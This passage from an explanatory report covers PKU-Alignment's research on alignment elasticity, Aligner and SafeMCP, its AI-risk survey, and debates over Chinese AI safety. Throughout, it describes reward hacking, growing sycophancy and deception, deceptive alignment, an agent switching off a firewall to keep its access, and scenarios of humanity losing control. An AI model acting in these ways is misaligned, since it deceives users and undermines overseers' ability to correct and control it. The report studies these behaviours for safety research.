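Evidence from pre-training also suggests that the timing of training data matters as well as its amount. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI, at about 1 percent of the data, cut how often the models chose a misaligned action from 45 to 9 percent. After standard alignment training, the rate was 13.2 percent for models that had seen such documents throughout pre-training, and 15.2 percent for models that had seen far fewer of them, only in the last 1 percent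 of pre-training.

Tice and colleagues cite elasticity as a reason to work on pre-training, and their results support the view that early training leaves lasting tendencies. But they saw no evidence of elasticity when they trained their models further on harmless data. All of the models, including those with good pre-training, also became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

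Most of these experiments used small open models with much less safety training than a commercial system receives. They are good evidence that fine-tuning can quickly reverse alignment, but weaker evidence that the size of the pre-training dataset is the reason.

### What it means for the group's own methods

Safe RLHF also works by fine-tuning, but Ji and colleagues did not test it for elasticity. They found elasticity with both ordinary fine-tuning and a method that learns directly from preferences, so there is little reason to assume that Safe RLHF is exempt.

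The group also publishes its models, so anyone can train them further. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that if reversing alignment became easy, open release would favour attackers over defenders. They suggest cleaning the pre-training data, which is expensive, and developing alignment methods that change more than a model's surface behaviour. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends their theory to individual training examples. It finds that examples far from what the aligned model would predict cause more reversion than others, so selecting later training data carefully might reduce it.

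Work at OpenAI suggests that training can make alignment more durable. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) devoted 5 percent of a model's reinforcement learning data to traits such as honesty and caution. When they later trained the model to give bad medical advice, its alignment declined less than that of a comparison model trained with the same computing power. They have not yet isolated the cause.

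### Aligner: correcting the answer

Another approach is to leave the main model unchanged and correct what it writes. PKU-Alignment tried this before it published its work on elasticity. In *Aligner*, presented at the NeurIPS 2024 conference, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to take a question and another model's answer and write a better answer. If the original is good enough, Aligner copies it. Wang Yizhou is not an author of the paper.

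The training data came from about 27,000 questions. Several open models answered them, and GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators revised the answers where necessary. Aligner first practised copying answers unchanged, then learnt to make corrections by minimising this loss:

L = −E[log μ(y_c | y_o, x)]

Here x is the question, y_o the original answer, y_c the corrected answer, and μ the probability Aligner assigns to the correction. Correcting an answer is easier than writing one from scratch, so a small model can help a much larger one. Aligner also needs no access to the larger model's parameters, so it can work with commercial models available only over the internet.

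The team tested one 7-billion-parameter Aligner on 11 models, and it improved their harmlessness by an average of 23.8 percent. The abstract also reports a 68.9 percent gain in "helpfulness", but this is the average of separate tests of empathy and reasoning. On the two datasets that scored helpfulness directly, the average gain was 21.9 percent. Models that already had strong safety training gained less. For example, Llama2-70B-Chat's harmlessness rose by only 2.4 and 4.1 percent on the two datasets, and its helpfulness fell by 6.6 percent on one of them.

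Further training of the main model does not change Aligner, so Aligner still corrects answers even if the main model loses its own alignment. But every answer requires a second model, and anyone who runs the main model privately can leave Aligner out. Aligner is also a fine-tuned language model, so further training could presumably weaken it too. *Stream Aligner* (2025) adapts the method to correct each sentence as the main model writes it, so later sentences can build on the corrected ones.

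### SafeMCP: limiting an agent's tools

Correcting text is less useful when an AI agent can act, because a harmful action may be impossible to undo. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) instead limits which tools an agent can obtain. Many agents find tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from Anthropic for connecting models to outside software and data. SafeMCP runs on the server that supplies the tools. Its first author is Lichao Wang, an intern at BAAI. Ji and Yang are also authors, but Wang Yizhou is not.

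When an agent asks to use a tool, SafeMCP predicts the resulting state of the system and classes it as safe, critical or unsafe. A critical state is still safe, but some available action could lead from it to disaster. If the predicted state is unsafe, SafeMCP blocks the request. Otherwise it allows the action and removes dangerous tools from the list the agent sees next. For example, an agent with an administrator's account might switch off a firewall to keep its access. If SafeMCP hides the tool for doing that, the agent can still finish its task by opening only the connection it needs.

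In the ideal case, the agent may choose only from this set:

Φ* = {a ∈ A : P(s′ is unsafe | s, a) = 0}

A is the set of all tool actions, s is the current state, and s′ is the next state. SafeMCP has to estimate these probabilities, so a wrong estimate can let a dangerous tool through or hide a useful one. The team first trained it to predict the results of actions, then trained it on 2,000 worked examples of safety reasoning, and finally used reinforcement learning to reward correct safety labels and tool choices.

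On the team's own test of 112 prompts about power-seeking, SafeMCP reached safety scores of 0.92 with GPT-4o-mini, 0.97 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.88 with Llama-3.1-8B, where 1 is the maximum. ToolEmu, an outside benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools, also shows the cost in usefulness:

| Agent | Safety without SafeMCP | Safety with SafeMCP | Usefulness without | Usefulness with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
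| GPT-4o | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

In tests, SafeMCP made agents much safer, and most lost little usefulness. On AgentHarm, a benchmark with 176 harmful and 176 harmless requests, SafeMCP wrongly blocked only about 1 percent of the harmless ones with GPT-4o. But the team built its training data with tools from ToolEmu and AgentHarm, so SafeMCP had already been trained on the kinds of tools in both tests. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet got its safety judgements to carry over to new settings without extensive local data. All the tests were simulations, and the agents were old models by 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how well SafeMCP would restrain a current agent on a real system.

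## What do the researchers say about AI risk, and how have Western observers read them?

PKU-Alignment's fullest statement on AI risk is *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field that the group wrote with outside researchers. The survey had reached its fourth version by February 2024, and *ACM Computing Surveys* published it in November 2025 with the subtitle *A Contemporary Survey*. Wang, Yang and Zhu are among its 24 authors.

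### The survey's case for alignment

The researchers argue that AI systems have a growing effect on society and bring serious risks. They identify misalignment, in which a system behaves in ways people did not intend, as a significant source of those risks, and present alignment research as a way to address it. In a footnote, they acknowledge that misuse and negligence also cause harm, so alignment alone would not make AI safe.

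As evidence, Ji and colleagues cite research in which untruthful answers, flattery of the user and deception got worse as language models grew. They trace most misalignment to two faults in training. In reward hacking, a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted, because the score measures only part of that. In goal misgeneralisation, the score is right but the system learns the wrong goal from it. For example, agents trained on the video game CoinRun could score well by learning either to fetch the coin or to reach the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agents often ignored it and headed for the end, playing as skilfully as before.

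It can be hard to tell which fault is to blame. Suppose a chatbot trained to be helpful and harmless gives a detailed harmful answer. If annotators would have marked that answer down, the chatbot has learnt the wrong goal. But if they had been rewarding whatever looked most helpful, it has learnt what they taught it. Safe RLHF addresses the second possibility by having annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

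The survey also describes problems with human feedback. Annotators bring the biases of their own cultures, some mislead on purpose, and some tasks are too hard for them to judge. A single reward model may fail to represent the values of a diverse society. These criticisms apply to the group's own work, since only about 70 people supplied the judgements behind Safe RLHF.

Ji and colleagues openly discuss human extinction as one kind of existential risk, a broader term for anything that could destroy humanity's long-term potential, including permanent stagnation. They quote the 2023 statement by AI scientists and public figures that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". They also cite two polls. In one, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that advanced AI's long-run effect would be extremely bad, with human extinction as an example.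 In the other, 36 percent of researchers in language processing thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. Ji and colleagues warn that such answers may depend on the wording of the questions.

The argument for taking these risks seriously comes from the researcher Richard Ngo, and has four conditions:

1. People build superintelligent systems.
2. Those systems pursue large-scale goals.
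3. The goals conflict with human intentions and values.
4. Humanity loses control of its future as a result.

Ji and colleagues call the chances of these four conditions "non-trivial" but give no figures. The figures matter because all four conditions have to hold. If each has an 80 percent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent, but at 20 percent each it is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent. Two people could therefore accept the whole argument and still have estimates that differ by a factor of 256. Ji and colleagues are committed to taking extinction seriously, but not to any view of how likely it is.

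### RICE, training and checking

The survey gives alignment four aims, which it abbreviates as RICE. Robustness means a system keeps behaving well in unfamiliar conditions or under attack. Interpretability means people can understand how it reaches its decisions. Controllability means they can direct, correct and stop it. Ethicality means it respects human norms and values.

Alignment work has two parts. Forward alignment means training models with human feedback and teaching them to cope with situations that differ from the training data. Backward alignment means checking whether the training worked and limiting the damage if it didn't, including through safety tests, research on how models work inside, and governance by states, companies and outside bodies. The two form a cycle because problems found in checking can guide the next round of training. The team followed this cycle on a small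 scale when it red-teamed its Beaver models between rounds of training.

RICE is a useful checklist, but it doesn't settle what to do when its aims conflict. A system that always obeys is highly controllable but will also obey an unethical order. The Tong Test, which Wang and Zhu published a few months earlier, includes such a conflict, in which a child asks for sharp scissors.

Jiaming Ji, the survey's first author, has also presented the scheme to Western alignment researchers. Ji gave a talk, *Deceptive Alignment & Thinking Monitor in LLMs*, for FAR.AI, an American safety research organisation. It began with forward and backward alignment, then turned to models that may only appear to be aligned. Ji used the comparison with springs from the group's elasticity paper to explain why a model might return to its earlier behaviour.

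### Who signed it

Sixteen of the 24 authors list Peking University as their affiliation. The others include researchers at Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon, the University of Southern California and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The first four authors, who contributed equally, are all from Peking University, and Yang is the corresponding author. Wang, Zhu, Yike Guo of Hong Kong and Wen Gao of Peking University are listed last, after Yang.

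Gao and Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor who later chaired BAAI, had already co-written a paper with others in 2021 on the security risks of AGI and possible countermeasures. Some of the university's senior scientists were therefore concerned about advanced AI before ChatGPT and PKU-Alignment's best-known papers appeared.

Wang was willing to put his name to a paper that discusses human extinction as a real possibility, but the paper isn't his personal forecast. It surveys the views of researchers in the field, and a senior co-author among 24 need not share every emphasis. Yang is more closely tied to the paper because he was its corresponding author.

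Yang has also said publicly that the group's best-known technique is not enough. In the abstract of his talk at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, *Safe and Value Alignment Towards Large AI Models*, he promises to explain how researchers can "move beyond RLHF" to methods that are safer, more adaptable and more scalable. This fits his group's findings on elasticity, but it concerns methods and does not estimate the danger.

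### Concordia AI

Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng, who also co-wrote the survey, work at Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation for AI safety and governance that Tse founded and runs. It advises on safety, supports AI safety researchers in China, and promotes cooperation between China and other countries. In its first newsletter, *AI Safety in China #1*, Concordia AI describes itself as a social enterprise that no government or political group funds or controls. The statement does not name its funders.

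An organisation can be independent of state money and still have ties to the state. According to GovAI's *Brian Tse*, a profile from a British-founded research centre on AI governance, Tse advises the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Tse also sits on the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance and serves as an expert for a national think tank. Tse was also a senior adviser to the Partnership on AI, a Western-led industry and non-profit body. Concordia AI was one of the Chinese organisations at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*.

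The survey brought this policy network together with a university laboratory. Much of its argument about catastrophe draws on Western writers such as Ngo, Nick Bostrom and Yoshua Bengio, so it is not a distinctively Chinese theory of AI risk.

### Zhu's speech on the AI narrative

Zhu took a very different tone when he addressed a Chinese audience at Peking University's Guanghua New Year Forum on 11 January 2025. Yuan Yuan's article for *Economic View* (2025), an outlet run by the state's China News Service, combines the speech with an interview. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the article into English later that month.

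Zhu described the race to general AI as a struggle for confidence and for "control of the narrative". He argued that the United States has persuaded the world that nobody can compete without enormous amounts of data, computing power and advanced chips. Companies elsewhere then lose heart and invest cautiously, capital flows to America, and the supposed American lead becomes real. Zhu urged China to stop following foreign narratives and to "create world-class technology through Chinese thought". He recommended BIGAI's "small data, big tasks" approach, though he also counted the huge amount of data produced by China's population among its advantages.

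The article barely discusses safety. It presents the Tong Test as useful for safety and governance but does not mention losing control of a superhuman system, a danger covered at length in the survey that lists Zhu as an author. Zhu also saw a use for AI in governance, proposing large simulations of society to explore how China should govern itself.

These positions are compatible, since a person can think that advanced AI is dangerous and also want his country to build it first. But the two texts differ so much in emphasis that neither is enough to establish Zhu's whole view, and the speech is not evidence of what Wang or Yang thinks. There is also some tension between the speech and the survey's reliance on foreign ideas.

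### The warning about BIGAI

The sharpest Western warning about these institutions concerns BIGAI, not PKU-Alignment. CSET, which studied the institute's goals, staff and research, stresses that BIGAI has state backing and openly aims at AGI. BIGAI had recruited about 30 leading scientists educated at American and British universities, several of whom had trained under US government programmes. Zhu told senior state bodies that the project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era drive that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite.

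CSET advised the United States and its allies to watch China's AI development more closely, especially through open sources, as a basis for practical engagement. It cited the strategic impact that a successful Chinese AGI programme would have.

The warning applies to PKU-Alignment only through Zhu and the staff the two institutions share. The study describes an effort to build AGI by a different route from the language models that PKU-Alignment works on. It is good evidence of what Zhu wanted from the state, but it only weakly supports conclusions about why Yang's students study harmful answers.

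### Is the concern sincere?

Other observers ask whether Chinese scientists mean what they say about risk. In June 2025, more than a year and a half after the survey was made public, Thomas Mahnken of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, told a congressional hearing he suspected that China was having "no parallel conversation" about the dangers of AI.

Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a 2026 newsletter essay, quotes Mahnken and takes the opposite view. It covers three other scientists: Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University. Its main argument is that these scientists were probably not trying to fool foreigners, because they mostly spoke in Chinese, at events in China, and nobody promoted their remarks abroad.

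That argument doesn't help PKU-Alignment much, because the group writes its main papers in English for international conferences. Another test from Logogram suits it better. According to the essay, some experts may talk about safety to join a global class of far-sighted thinkers, and this is more likely the more recent and less substantial their work is. PKU-Alignment has been publishing data, code and trained models since 2023, and the elasticity paper exposed a weakness in the kind of training the group promotes. A team interested only in appearances would have had little reason to publish that paper.

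Two of the essay's criticisms relate more closely to the group. It describes the 2021 paper by Huang, Gao and their colleagues as similar to Western thinking in outline but confused in detail. For instance, the paper recommends using evolutionary algorithms to give AGI human values, then calls this extremely difficult and turns to copying the whole human brain. The essay also criticizes BAAI, which Huang chairs, for producing little safety research despite his warnings. This criticism is relevant to Yang's safety post at BAAI, but not to his university team's publications.

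One reader who replied to the essay thought its examples made Chinese thinking look "narrow and shallow". The reader found only eight clusters of AI safety papers in CSET's map of scientific research in which China's share was above 10 percent. Safe reinforcement learning, the field PKU-Alignment came from, was one of the eight.

The American podcaster Nathan Labenz spent two weeks in China in July 2026 and described the trip in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. He found Chinese safety research concentrated in universities, since China lacks the independent non-profits in which much of the Western field began. He asked a professor who had published widely on safety whether colleagues compared over lunch their estimates of the chance of doom. The professor said no and asked whether Americans really did that. Labenz promised not to name the people he met, so the exchange is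 not evidence about anyone in Yang's group.

Labenz also looked for an approach to alignment rooted in Chinese philosophy, and found none. One professor explained that his generation were all engineers who had never studied Chinese philosophy. This suggests that Zhu's call for AI built on Chinese thought had little influence on safety researchers. Labenz concluded that they wanted AI to follow clear rules and obey reliably, rather than have a character of its own. The Tong Test is a partial exception, since an agent earns marks for moving a cup to safety without being asked.

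Western and international researchers have engaged more directly with the group's papers. The group's elasticity paper won an ACL prize, and Tice and colleagues cited it as a reason to study pre-training. The prize and the citation concerned the technical research and did not judge the researchers' motives or China's policies.

### Is it content control under another name?

China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes a national standard that requires AI developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. Some of the 31 risks it lists match international practice, but violations of "core socialist values" come first, including "undermining national unity and social stability". China Media Project argues that such rules put the regime's political security above users' safety. This raises the question of whether Chinese groups that train models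 to avoid harm count dissent as harm.

Of the 14 harm categories in BeaverTails, only political controversy is plainly political. The others cover harms that moderators in most countries would recognise, such as theft, self-harm, child abuse and making weapons. The prompts came from Anthropic's red-teaming rather than a Chinese censorship list.

The charge is stronger against PKU-SafeRLHF, the later dataset, which Wang did not co-author. Two of its 19 categories, endangering national security and disrupting public order, are much closer to the language of the standard. Every country has legitimate laws on both subjects, but Chinese authorities have also used such terms against peaceful critics. The names alone don't show how the annotators applied the categories. A better test would be whether the answers marked as harmful only for political reasons describe bombings or merely criticise officials.

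Even then, the method would be neutral, because a cost model learns from whatever labels it is given. If a company labelled criticism of the government as harmful, Safe RLHF would suppress that criticism just as it suppresses recipes for methamphetamine. The same is true of ordinary RLHF used by an American company. The group's work could serve censorship, but much of it has nothing to do with political speech. SafeMCP stops agents from acquiring dangerous tools, and the elasticity paper applies to any behaviour a developer trains into a model.

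Safety researchers elsewhere in China were also looking beyond harmful content. In a 2024 review of Chinese safety work, Concordia AI found that evaluations were focusing more on power-seeking and on chemical and biological misuse, "rather than just toxicity, bias, and content security".

### How the Chinese debate had shifted by late 2026

By 2025, Chinese institutions were discussing catastrophic risk more openly. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, noted that China was investing heavily in AI while talking more concretely about the dangers of the most advanced systems. In February 2025, China launched an association that it presents as its counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. In November, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, published a 58-page safety report. The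 report's list of frontier risks included "alignment resistance" and AI that becomes aware of itself, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

China's leader, Xi Jinping, opened the World AI Conference in July 2026 with a speech that called for better safeguards against loss of control, and for monitoring and emergency systems to "keep AI under human control". Labenz, who read it in a translation by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, thought it more cautious than anything a prominent American politician had said. He also considered the suspicion that "loss of control" really means loss of social control, which he judged incomplete rather than wrong. The government could want to keep control of both AI and the public.

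The regulator followed in September, drawing attention to loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Ideas from a 2023 academic survey by PKU-Alignment and its co-authors had become part of official language. There is no evidence that the survey caused this, and by 2026 many others in China were making the same points. Labenz, using Concordia AI's database, estimates that China produced a couple of safety papers a month in 2023 and 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026.

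Safety practices have changed less than the way people talk about AI risk. Labenz found that Chinese models still had weaker safeguards than those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the Chinese companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish plans for managing frontier risks had not done so. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold.
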